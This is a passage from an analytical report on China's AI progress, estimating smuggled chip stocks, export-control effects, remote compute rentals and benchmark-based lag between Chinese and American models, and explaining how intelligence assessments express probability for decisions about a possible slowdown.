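Epoch AI therefore discounts the allegations, then scales them up to account for undetected smuggling. It assumes that investigators have detected about a quarter of all smuggling, and treats anything from 10% to 80% as plausible. Nobody has measured this rate for chips. Epoch AI based it partly on detection rates for tax evasion, about 25%, and corporate fraud, about 33%. The listed cases add up to 282,000 H100e, and dividing that by a quarter would give 1.1 million. Because of the discounts, the median estimate is lower, at about 530,000, with a 90% interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

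A separate Epoch AI calculation starts from the market inside China, where selling the chips is legal. It multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each sells in a year, then adds an allowance for chips that bypass the sellers. For 2024 it assumes between 38 and 150 sellers, each handling about 200 to 12,000 chips. This gives a median of 700,000 H100e and an even wider interval, from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

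Epoch AI combines the two calculations into a median estimate of 660,000 H100e, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of China's computing, excluding what it rents abroad. At the top of the interval, most of the chips in China would be smuggled. The combined interval is narrower than either calculation's own interval because Epoch AI averaged simulated results from both, so errors in one partly cancel errors in the other. They cancel less if the same errors affect both calculations. Several cases appear in both, and the Supermicro chips may overlap with those that reporters found on sale in China, so the interval probably understates the uncertainty somewhat.

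Other estimates are similar. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. Zakaria estimates 378,000 chips through 2025, and Epoch AI estimates 466,000. The gap is wider in H100e, 452,000 against 660,000, because Epoch AI thinks more of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Nvidia's newer and faster Blackwell models.

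These figures agree partly because they share sources. Zakaria started from the CNAS estimate, Epoch AI took its ranges for sellers and sales largely from CNAS, and all of them rely on the same few press investigations. The Supermicro indictment alone raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 by 30%, from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e, and another court document could do the same. An official's argument that China is short of chips should therefore hold with 1.6 million smuggled H100e, not only with 660,000.

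### Permission to sell and chips that arrive

American policy on chip sales to China has changed direction several times since the spring of 2025, and the number of chips arriving has often not matched it. The United States stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025 and allowed them again in July, but China then restricted imports itself. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in October, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA Posts Record Q3 on Blackwell Ultra, Eyes Strong Q4*, and Fortune's *Nvidia blows past revenue targets and forecasts continued strong demand* (2025) described the company's data-centre chip sales to China as essentially nil. Those figures leave out smuggled chips, which by Epoch AI's estimate brought China about three times as much computing in 2025 as in 2024.

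The H200, a much stronger chip, followed a similar course. President Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell it to approved Chinese customers. In January, the Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), replaced its presumption of refusal with case-by-case review in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The rule capped shipments of each product to China at half the quantity shipped to American customers. By the end of May, Chinese companies had asked for 3.4 million chips and BIS had approved 879,000, according to congressional records reported in The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). If all the approved chips had arrived, they would have added nearly a third to Zakaria's total.

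Few of the approved chips reached Chinese buyers. The records label the entries "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) adds that no H200 had reached a Chinese buyer by May, and that a Commerce official described shipments in July as very few. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* cites two people who told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong by early November because Beijing would not let them in. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

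Nvidia's accounts are hard to reconcile with a stockpile of that size. The company sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter to late October, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. A server with eight H200s had cost roughly $300,000 in China a year earlier, and at that price $2.4 billion would buy about 65,000 chips. Either most of the chips in Hong Kong are missing from those sales figures, or the sources exaggerated. On 17 November Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping these chips to China.

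Beijing's refusal matters more than the exact number. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* describes a widespread Chinese view that imported chips are useful but would make the country's AI depend on a supply that Washington can cut off. Refusing chips for this reason protects China's own chip industry and is not evidence of restraint in AI. If the stockpile is real, Beijing could add about a fifth to China's computing power by reversing its decision.

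Prices help show whether a country cannot get chips or no longer wants them. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) in mainland China, about three times the price a year earlier. Scarce imports would not have raised prices that much if Chinese laboratories had lost interest in frontier AI.

### What China makes for itself

Huawei planned to make about 750,000 of its latest AI chip in 2026, according to Wall Street Journal reporting in Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*. If each chip matches the computing power of Huawei's earlier 910C, about 0.77 H100e, that year's production would add about 580,000 H100e. Zakaria credited Huawei with about 700,000 H100e in total since the start of 2024. Domestic supply is therefore growing quickly, but it still falls far short of demand.

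CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* explains that export controls on chipmaking equipment limit the quality and quantity of the chips China can make. Memory is another bottleneck. An AI processor needs stacks of high-bandwidth memory to supply data fast enough, and the United States restricts exports of that memory too. Huawei can ship only as many finished chips as the scarcer of the two parts allows. The Chinese memory maker CXMT is trying to produce its own high-bandwidth memory, and if it succeeds, domestic output could grow substantially in 2027 and 2028. Analysts who want early warning of a faster Chinese program should therefore watch memory factories as closely as processor factories.

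It is less clear whether frontier laboratories can train on these chips. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reported that an earlier DeepSeek model was late because the company had tried to use Huawei hardware. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Cunningham's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines this and several similar claims. DeepSeek is now training its next flagship, V5, on Huawei chips, according to the Journal's sources. A strong V5 trained mainly on them would be important evidence against a stall, because the domestic chips in the table, and any that Huawei adds, would then count towards frontier training. A failure would be weaker evidence for a stall, since the cause might be immature software that engineers could fix within a year.

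### Computing rented abroad

Chinese companies can also use chips that never enter China. From October 2023, American rules barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" with its headquarters in China. As National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains, the rules did not expressly cover a data centre in Malaysia that kept the chips and sold only their computing power. Chinese companies became large customers of such data centres. King's *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (2026) calculated that renting even a modest share of American cloud computing could be raising China's total computing power by more than 60%. Zakaria's figures imply an increase of 56%.

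BIS issued a rule in November 2026 to stop this, and it took effect on the 19th. Foreign data centres now need a licence to give Chinese companies access to more than a fixed amount of computing. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* equates that limit to about 760 H100s. Operators cannot avoid it by spreading the work over several linked sites (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026).

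The rule has several gaps. Chinese companies can still lease data centres inside the United States, according to The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions*. The rule also excludes systems that recommend content without generating it. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) calls this exclusion narrow, but the operator of the two largest sites in Johor, the Malaysian state where most of this computing is, earns 69% of its revenue from a company with a leading short-video platform. ChinaTalk believes that company is ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, whose main business is recommending videos. The rule's legal basis is also open to dispute. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had previously advised that selling computing capacity fell outside its regulations.

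In the same article, ChinaTalk replaced its April estimate of rented computing with a new model. Rented chips, at about 1.2 million H100e, now make up about a fifth of China's computing, down from more than a third, but still a third of what ChinaTalk considers usable for frontier training. This implies a total of roughly 6 million H100e, more than double the April figure. Because the method changed, the difference does not measure seven months of growth, and ChinaTalk calls the new numbers illustrative. Some of the difference must still be growth, since Epoch AI's data show that sites in Johor and on the nearby Indonesian island of Batam, with tenants who are probably Chinese, added about 700,000 H100e between January and October.

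Based on the new model, ChinaTalk expects China's frontier computing to be delayed by slightly more than a month by the end of 2028 for every tenth of China's rented computing that the rule stops. The six-month delay in the article's title would therefore require stopping a little over half of the rented computing. If the same rate held, stopping all of it would cause a delay of about a year. ChinaTalk expects the delay in capability to be shorter than the delay in computing, given how much a follower can copy.

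Reports of delays at Chinese developers appeared within days of the rule. Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, missed its planned November release of a model called GLM-5.5. Moonshot AI expects the interval between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, which has not happened. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report in The Business Times, attributes both claims to unnamed sources. The rule is very unlikely to have caused Z.AI to miss its November date, because it took effect only on the 19th and gave existing operators until 17 February 2027 to obtain licences. One of the sources attributed the delay partly to better American safeguards against distillation and expected the rule to push the release back further.

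The companies' behaviour before the rule is more telling, because it is what one would expect if controls were holding them back. According to Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026), Chinese companies were trying to reserve overseas capacity in early November because they expected tighter rules. ByteDance and Alibaba had also applied to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Southeast Asia, and BIS returned the applications without acting on them.

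### From few chips to a stalled program

If the rule works and China ends 2027 badly short of chips, the shortage by itself would be weak evidence that its AI program has stalled, because controls would cause a shortage whether the program was dying or merely held back. As an invented example, if a shortage has a probability of 0.9 when the threat has lapsed and 0.75 when it is live, the likelihood ratio is 1.2. An official who started with a 0.8 probability of a live threat would end at 0.77. A ratio much above 1 would require a reason to think that a live Chinese program could have avoided the shortage.

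A shortage can also barely affect the best-supplied project. Corvino assigned 128,000 H100e to all training in China, divided among twenty developers. If Beijing put a tenth of Zakaria's 2.8 million H100e into one project, that project would have more than twice Corvino's total for all training. Companies can also move chips from serving users to training. In mid-November DeepSeek began limiting the length of documents its chatbot would read, and the Journal's sources said it was giving training priority. Complaints from Chinese users about slow chatbots may therefore mean that training is speeding up.

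Such pooling has limits. Chips can train a model together only if fast links connect them, and China's chips are scattered across many owners and sites. One of the country's largest data centres, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, the largest in the United States. But removing all rented chips from ChinaTalk's new model still leaves about 2.4 million H100e of frontier-usable computing, which by ChinaTalk's comparison is twice what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. The most useful figure for judging the threat is the largest amount of computing China could use in a single training run, and nobody has published a good estimate of it.

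Better methods also let a laboratory do more with the chips it has. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* argues that scarcity probably encouraged many of the efficient techniques that Chinese laboratories have published, and that Chinese chip production sped up as American controls tightened. Beijing wanted its own chips before the controls, so the timing does not prove that they caused the speedup, but the faster production suggests that the controls will become less effective over time. Analysts told Lin, in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, that they expect Huawei to fill part of the gap by 2027, but that Chinese models will fall further behind before then.

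According to CFR, the computing used in a frontier training run has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018. If limited supply meant that a Chinese developer could only double its computing each year, it would fall about six months further behind that trend annually. But the rival premise concerns what would happen if the leader slowed down, so this widening gap would not prove that China was out of the race. If the leader did slow down, the trend would flatten, and a developer that doubled its computing every year would begin to catch up.

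Controls can still give a government that wants to slow down more time. But a shortage they cause is weak evidence of a lasting lapse, because officials in Washington and Beijing can reverse the decisions behind it. Washington reversed its decision on the H20 within three months. A new administration could license the 3.4 million chips that Chinese companies asked for, and Beijing could admit whatever is waiting in Hong Kong. An American government that relied on the controls to justify a slowdown would have to keep enforcing them, and checking that they worked, for as long as the slowdown lasted.

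A Chinese analyst who counted American chips would find no shortage. ChinaTalk cites an expected 56 gigawatts of American data-centre capacity by the end of 2026, and a forecast that Chinese companies would have leased about 4 gigawatts abroad by 2029. From a chip count, Beijing can learn only that the United States is able to race. To conclude that the United States was no longer a threat, it would need evidence about what Americans had decided to do.

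### What would count as a stall

To apply the definition of a stalled rival to chips, suppose the feared capability needs *k* times as much computing as the rival could put into one project today. Suppose also that each year the rival's available computing grows by a factor of *g* and better methods divide the amount needed by *e*. After *T* years, the rival can make up a shortfall of up to a factor of (*g* × *e*)^*T*. For a leader considering a slowdown of *T* years, the rival has stalled only if *k* is larger than this factor.

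If methods improve threefold a year, a rival that never adds another chip can make up a ninefold shortfall in computing in two years. If its computing also doubles every year, it can make up a 36-fold shortfall in that time. Without a leader to copy, the rival's methods might improve only 1.5-fold a year, which would make up just over a twofold shortfall if it added no chips. The yearly improvement in methods therefore matters as much as the chip count. *k* is also unknown, because nobody knows how much computing the feared capability requires. A cautious analyst would therefore repeat the calculation with a range of values and call the program stalled only if that conclusion held for nearly all of them.

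The calculation should use the top of the plausible range for the rival's chip stock, including smuggled chips and an allowance for any in undeclared facilities. It should also use the growth rate the rival could achieve if export controls ended, since a rival that would speed up without them is being held back. China in late 2026 easily fails this test. In H100e terms, its companies asked for more chips in six months than Zakaria thought the whole country had, and Huawei alone may be adding a fifth of that total each year.

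A pause in supply would also have to last, because installed chips keep working for years and even a complete halt in deliveries would leave the stock almost intact at first. Moonshot's interval between major models could stretch to a year or more, and Huawei plans new chips in 2027, 2028 and 2029, so less than a year of low supply would not be enough to tell a stalled program from a slow one. A reasonable minimum would be eighteen months with every source of supply low throughout, which would cover one stretched release cycle and at least one new generation of Huawei chips. But according to ChinaTalk's analysis of a possible American slowdown, China is only six to seven months behind. American companies could not safely stop and wait for the chip data to confirm a stall, because their lead would run out long before the eighteen months ended. They would have to slow by less than their lead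 while the data came in, or find quicker evidence elsewhere.

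## What released models show about the rival's progress

Outsiders can start testing a new model the day its developer releases it, while chip data may take eighteen months to confirm a stall. The model's scores also reflect things a chip count misses, such as the researchers' skill and any smuggled chips they used. But a government considering a slowdown needs to know how many months ahead it is and whether its lead is growing, and test scores don't directly show either.

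### From scores to months

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks for testing models. A benchmark stops being useful once the best models can do nearly all of it, so Epoch AI combines dozens of them into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The scale is set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, which the American company OpenAI released in August 2025, scores 150. The best score in the world has been rising by about 15 points a year (Epoch AI puts the rate since September 2024 at 14), so a model 7.5 points below the best score is about six months behind.

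The conversion from points to months holds only while the best score keeps rising at the same rate. Epoch AI found that it began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024. At the earlier pace, a gap of 7.5 points would have equaled more than eleven months.

Analysts can also measure the gap without a trend line, by finding when the leader first passed the score of the rival's current best model. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. American models first passed that score on 18 November 2025, with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, so Kimi K2.6 was five months behind when it came out. Three days after that release, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4 and made the gap 7.8 points, or a little over six months at the trend rate. The two methods differ by a month because the frontier rises in jumps, while the trend line is smooth.

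A lag that analysts look up in this way is useful because it grows by exactly one day per day until the rival releases a better model, however good the leader's next model is. A gap in points or a place in a ranking, by contrast, can change overnight.

### Why a steady lag means a moving rival

If the leader gains *a* points a year and the rival gains *b*, the lag changes by 1 − *b*/*a* months every month. The lag stays the same if the two gain equally, and grows by one month every month if the rival stops. The table starts from a lag of six months and a leader that gains 15 points a year.

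| Rival's yearly gain (points) | Lag after one year |
|---|---|
| 20 | 2 months |
| 15 | 6 months |
| 10 | 10 months |
| 7.5 | 12 months |
| 0 | 18 months |

To stay seven months behind the leader, China must make a full year's progress every year. An official who hears the same figure each year may mistake the steady lag for a lack of progress. Only a change in the lag, not its size, shows whether a rival is slowing relative to the leader.

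### What the measurements have found

At the start of 2026, Epoch AI calculated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The lag ranged from four months to fourteen, peaking in May 2024, when a Chinese model first beat GPT-4, an OpenAI model from March 2023. Epoch AI measured the lag for every day in the period and treated scores within one point of each other as equal.

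A later calculation compares open-weight models with closed ones, which is nearly the same comparison because almost all the leading Chinese models have been open-weight. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models lagged by an average of four months between January and late May 2026, compared with three months between 2023 and October 2025. The four-month figure comes from a lenient test, which counted an open-weight model as having caught up with an older closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of simulated re-estimates of their scores. When Epoch AI required a higher score outright, the lag was six months. The average gap was 8 points, which also converts to a little over six months. Six months is therefore a better estimate of the actual lag than four, which is the shortest lag the data could not rule out.

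Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have run their own tests of GLM-5.2, which Z.AI released in June 2026. AISI measures how well models can carry out cyberattacks, while CAISI tests a wider range of abilities. CAISI thought GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, used 70 short tasks and a set of simulated networks. One simulation requires a 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

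| Who assessed GLM-5.2 | What they assessed | Closest American model | Implied lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.AI itself | Coding | Between Claude Opus 4.7 (April 2026) and Opus 4.8 | 2 months or less |
| AISI | Short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| CAISI | Overall capability | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months |
| AISI | Simulated network attacks | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 7 months |

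All four assessments cover the same model, so the spread of at least five months comes entirely from who did the testing and what they tested. AISI considers the network attacks weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer of them. It also warns that its results apply only to cyber skills.

AISI's trend matters more than any of these levels for judging whether the rival has stalled. In its internal tests, open-weight models released between January and September 2025 were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier. By July 2026 the lag was 4 to 7 months, so Chinese developers had gained on the frontier even as it moved quickly. AISI did not expect this trend to predict whether they would match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that had made unusually large jumps that April. The evidence since then is mixed. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*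 uses a cyber version of the ECI and places GLM-5.3, Z.AI's August model, six to seven months behind closed models.

Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, which also campaigns for open models, compared open and closed models by the length of task they can complete half the time. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla found a lag of 4.4 months, with open models doubling their task length every 3.9 months and closed ones every 5.5. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about eleven months. But small changes in the rates change this estimate greatly. With doubling times of 4.5 and 5 months, catching up would take more than three years.

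Chinese progress does not appear to have stalled on any of these measurements. In December, Qian observed in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations had shown Chinese models behind throughout the past year, while people in Washington kept describing China as catching up. Both can be true, because China could have narrowed the gap during the year without closing it.

### A gap of three per cent and a gap of nine months

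Newspaper accounts in the second half of 2026 varied much more than the measurements. Within a week of Moonshot announcing Kimi K3 on 16 July, Chow (2026) wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the American lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks. The testing company Artificial Analysis ranked the model third in the world on its Intelligence Index, another composite of many benchmarks. By mid-September it was ninth because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had released stronger models (ABC News, *China closes the technology gap with the US*, 2026).

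Kimi K3 had not become worse, and in two months its lag could have grown by no more than two months. Rank is a poor measure of a national program because four American companies overtaking each other can push a Chinese model down several places even if its distance to the leader barely changes.

In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, 2026) reported that Bloomberg Intelligence analysts put the performance gap between US and Chinese models at about 3%, the smallest on record. It had been 15% earlier in the year and 9% in May. Seven weeks later, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the gap at up to nine months.

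A percentage gap doesn't convert to a fixed number of months, because the percentage depends on where the scale starts. On the ECI, for example, Kimi K2.6 was only 5% below GPT-5.5 Pro when it was six months behind. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 9% in May, and the ECI gap averaged about six months between January and May. If months are proportional to Bloomberg's percentages, 3% is roughly two months. China Daily quotes Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University giving a similar estimate of two to three months.

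The two reports' estimates would then differ by seven months. Ahmed's nine months is a forecast of what the lag could be if American companies and officials curb distillation. The lag at the time was probably six to seven months, judging by ChinaTalk's estimate and Barry's, so the forecast accounts for two or three months of the difference. The seven weeks between the reports account for less than two more. Probably about three months remain, and these must come from the tests and models that the analysts chose. Bloomberg's gap fell after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September, but Artificial Analysis rated some other Chinese models above DeepSeek's, so the analysts did not agree even on which Chinese model was best.

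The Artificial Analysis scores show how much the choice of tests can affect the measured gap. On data to 1 September, the best open-weight model was three points behind the leader, which seems to have scored about 63. Artificial Analysis then changed the tests in its index, and Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.1 scored only 53. In November, by Ahmed's account, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 47, a gap of 18 points. The gap widened partly because American models improved and partly because the tests changed, and separating the two effects would require scoring the same models on both versions of the index. An analyst who compared the September and November gaps directly could have wrongly concluded that China's position had collapsed.

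A benchmark that the best models have nearly mastered hides differences between them, so the tests sometimes have to change. On CyberGym, which asks models to find flaws in software, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and slightly beat the best American models, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. On ExploitBench, where a model has to turn known flaws in a web browser into working attacks, it scored 54.4%, compared with 78% for Claude Mythos 5. Both sets of scores come from Z.AI's own testing. China appears to have caught up if we judge by CyberGym, but ExploitBench, the harder test, suggests that it still has some way to go. Even there, GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 had two months earlier, which is hard to reconcile with a stall.

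### Tuned scores

Developers can train their models on material similar to the benchmarks that customers and journalists look at, which raises a model's scores more than its general ability. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* describes this as standard practice at a remarkable number of laboratories, many of which buy training data for whichever benchmarks they are behind on. American companies do it too. If everyone did it equally, it would inflate all the scores and leave the gap roughly the same.

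Some evidence suggests that Chinese developers tune their models more heavily for benchmarks. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, whose questions developers have not seen, and thinks heavier tuning is a plausible reason. CAISI wrote its own software-engineering test, so no developer could have trained on it, and GLM-5.2 scored far below Claude Opus 4.6 there, although Z.AI had claimed it was ahead of the newer Opus 4.7. Kimi K3 followed a similar pattern. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counts 35 benchmarks that Moonshot chose to publish, and Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. The Decoder reported that when AISI and CAISI tested the model together, it was far behind the leading American models on cyberattacks, though ahead of GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 may just be weak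 at cyberattacks, so the joint test doesn't prove that Moonshot's other scores are misleading.

If a developer tunes its models to public benchmarks by the same amount each year, its lag looks too short by a constant number of months, and the trend remains usable. The trend becomes misleading if tuning increases, and a laboratory whose real progress had slowed would have strong reason to tune more to reassure investors and officials. A narrowing gap on public benchmarks is therefore weaker evidence against a stall than a narrowing gap on private ones.

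Tuning is also unlikely to explain all of the rise of Chinese models. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that customers pay Anthropic for. Usage is harder to fake than a score, but it also depends on price, and Chinese models are cheap. One of AISI's simulated attacks cost about $85 to run with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

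### Models that stay inside the laboratory

Public tests compare released models, but the rival premise concerns what each side can build. A developer may hold back a model for months for safety or commercial reasons, or to keep competitors from learning about it. If the leader has a capability for *u* months before releasing it and the rival for *v* months, the true lag is the public lag plus *u* minus *v*. For example, if the public lag is six months, and American companies hold their models for three months and Chinese companies for one, China is actually eight months behind.

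Epoch AI warns that its figures may understate the lag because leading closed laboratories do not always release their most capable models. Chinese developers used to publish quickly, which kept *v* small, but Z.AI delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights because of the cyber risk. Withholding a model's weights while selling access to it has little effect on the measurement, since outsiders can still test the model. But if Chinese companies begin to keep entire models to themselves, public tests will show a growing lag even if their research has not slowed.

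Beijing faces the same difficulty when it judges the United States. If American companies announced a slowdown and released nothing for six months, Chinese testers could not tell whether the companies had stopped training or were privately using stronger models to speed up their research. Each side can use public releases to confirm that the other is advancing, but not that it has stopped.

### Distillation and the dispute over it

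A model's score can also overstate what its developer could do alone. Distillation, which means training on a stronger model's answers, gives a laboratory the results of years of another developer's experiments. Mahmood (2026), in *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, testified to a House committee that Anthropic had traced more than 16 million exchanges to about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and that one Chinese company, MiniMax, was responsible for over 13 million of those exchanges. The Business Times reported that Anthropic's count had reached nearly 200 million exchanges by November. OpenAI reported that some developers also used its models to filter their training data and to provide feedback in place of humans.

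The same House committee concluded in a 2025 report that DeepSeek had very probably used unlawful distillation to create R1, according to Mahmood. By mid-September 2026, the US government had accused China's AI developers of "industrial-scale distillation", ABC News reported. That month Anthropic said it had disrupted unauthorised distillation by several Chinese developers, including Z.AI and Moonshot, according to Lin. OpenAI said it had stopped an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning and linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot. Moonshot denied that Kimi K3's gains came from distillation and attributed them to architectural changes.

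Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse, and they hold the account records that would settle the matter. Moonshot has customers and investors to reassure. But the accusation and the denial may both be largely true, because a laboratory could have made a real advance in pretraining, which builds a model's basic abilities, and borrowed heavily in post-training, which refines how the model performs particular tasks. A new architecture mainly improves pretraining, and Kyle Chan of Brookings told Lin that copied answers matter more in post-training.

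Mahmood argues that the regularity of the lag is a sign of copying, because independent research would be very unlikely to keep Chinese models a few months behind year after year, whereas distillation would do so naturally. But the lag Epoch AI found varied from 4 to 14 months, which is not very regular. A steady lag would also appear if Chinese researchers read American papers, hired people who had worked in American laboratories or increased their computing power at about the same rate as the Americans. Most of these explanations also involve some American help, so the regularity is better evidence that China follows than that it copies answers. Mahmood concedes that the effect of distillation on China's speed is hard to estimate.

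The dispute matters to the rival premise because a follower that relies on copying cannot go much further than the models it copies. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, separate the capability China produces with its own computing, talent and data from the capability it gets from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and other means. They think the important question is what the gap would be if American companies slowed down. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without American help, which implies that the help shortens the lag by about seven months, or roughly half.

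If the leader paused, a developer that depended entirely on distillation would close most of the gap and then slow sharply, so its rapid progress in the first months would be misleading. China probably doesn't depend on distillation that heavily. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and a company can't learn how to pretrain a model of that size by questioning an American chatbot.

American companies have begun making their models harder to copy, which provides a rough test of how much distillation matters. If it matters as much as they claim, the Chinese lag should grow over the next release or two, first in skills that depend on post-training. If the lag stays the same, Chinese developers can do more on their own than their accusers believe. The result will be hard to interpret because chip restrictions tightened at the same time. Chan's distinction may help separate the two effects, since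 he expects the chip rules to have their main effect later, on the large pretraining runs behind new flagship models.

### What a stall would look like

The clearest sign would be a lag that grew by at least half a month every month across at least three successive flagship releases. Moonshot has released a major model about every six months, so three releases would take about eighteen months. A rival that began six months behind would by then be at least fifteen months behind.

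Every leading Chinese developer would have to show the same slowdown, because one company's failed training run is weak evidence about the whole country. The testers should work for neither side's companies, use private tasks they wrote after the models finished training, and score old and new models on the same version of the test. China's own scores should be nearly flat, because the lag would also grow if American progress sped up while China's continued at its old pace.

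Slowdowns of this size are large enough to measure. A rival that stopped completely would fall another 7.5 points behind on the ECI in six months, and one that continued at half speed would take a year to fall that far. Epoch AI's average gap of 8 points has a 90% interval from 7 to 11, so a change of 7.5 points would be detectable. A single model's score would not be enough, since the interval for Kimi K2.6 alone is 11 points wide, or almost nine months of progress. GLM-5.5 is so far only a few weeks late, which is much too short a delay to count as evidence of a slowdown.

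Besides slower progress, the best explanation for a growing lag is that Chinese companies have started to withhold their strongest models. They have reasons to do so, as Z.AI's caution over GLM-5.3 showed, and Beijing could order it. Requiring three releases helps to test this explanation. A single decision to hold every model back for an extra four months would widen the lag only once, by four months. To make it look as if they were progressing at half speed for eighteen months, the companies would have to keep lengthening the extra delay until it reached nine months, and they would lose sales to foreign and domestic competitors throughout. Those losses would matter less to a company that the state pays.

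The developers might also have shifted their focus from the most capable models to the cheapest ones, which DeepSeek's prices make plausible. Their frontier work would then really have slowed, but by choice, and they could resume it as soon as customers or the government wanted them to.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the full pattern has a probability of 0.8 if the threat has lapsed and 0.2 if the threat is live but the best models are unreleased. The likelihood ratio is then 4, and an official who began with a 0.8 probability of a live threat would lower it to 0.5. That would justify ending the race under the 0.625 threshold in Case 2, but not under the 0.25 threshold in Case 1. An official with the lower threshold would need further evidence, preferably of a kind that a Chinese company could not produce just by withholding its models.

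## Intelligence assessments and evidence of what the rival wants

Chip counts and test scores help show what a rival can build, but they are less useful for recognising whether it is holding back, because leaders usually make that decision in private. Governments therefore turn to intelligence agencies, whose analysts combine intercepted messages, informants' reports, satellite images and public documents. An intelligence assessment is a judgment analysts draw from these sources, usually about something they cannot observe directly.

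### Probability and confidence

American intelligence analysts follow a common standard, Intelligence Community Directive 203. Under its text, *Analytic Standards* (Office of the Director of National Intelligence, 2015), analysts should state how probable something is and, separately, how confident they are in the basis for that judgment. They must express the probability using one of two fixed sets of terms. The table below lists one set, and its last column shows where the thresholds from the three illustrative cases fall.

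| Term | Probability | Threshold within this range |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Case 3 (2.5%) |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | None |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Case 1 (25%) |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | None |
| Likely | 55–80% | Case 2 (62.5%) |
| Very likely | 80–95% | None |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | None |

Analysts' confidence depends on the number and quality of their sources and on how well they understand the subject. Two teams could both put the chance of a secret Chinese decision at 60%, one based on an informant in the right ministry and the other on three speeches. The directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence because readers easily mistake "high confidence" for "very likely". Congress demanded clearer statements of uncertainty in 2004, partly because of the flawed 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons. The National Intelligence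 University lists that estimate among those that used confidence language without explaining it.

Whether to race depends only on the probability, but confidence matters when deciding whether to wait, because a judgment based on thin evidence could change a great deal with the next good report. The fixed terms are also too coarse for deciding whether to race. "Unlikely" covers probabilities on both sides of 25%, the Case 1 threshold, so an official with that threshold who hears that a live threat is "unlikely" still doesn't know whether to stop racing and should ask for a number.

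The directive also tells analysts to consider other explanations, allow for deception and, where appropriate, name the observations that would change their minds. To take an invented example, an assessment of China's aims that met the standard might state that Chinese leaders are unlikely to have ordered a national effort to build AI that exceeds human ability. A separate sentence would express moderate confidence in that judgment because it relies on public plans and spending. The analysts would then name indicators that would lead them to revise it, such as a sudden pooling of chips.

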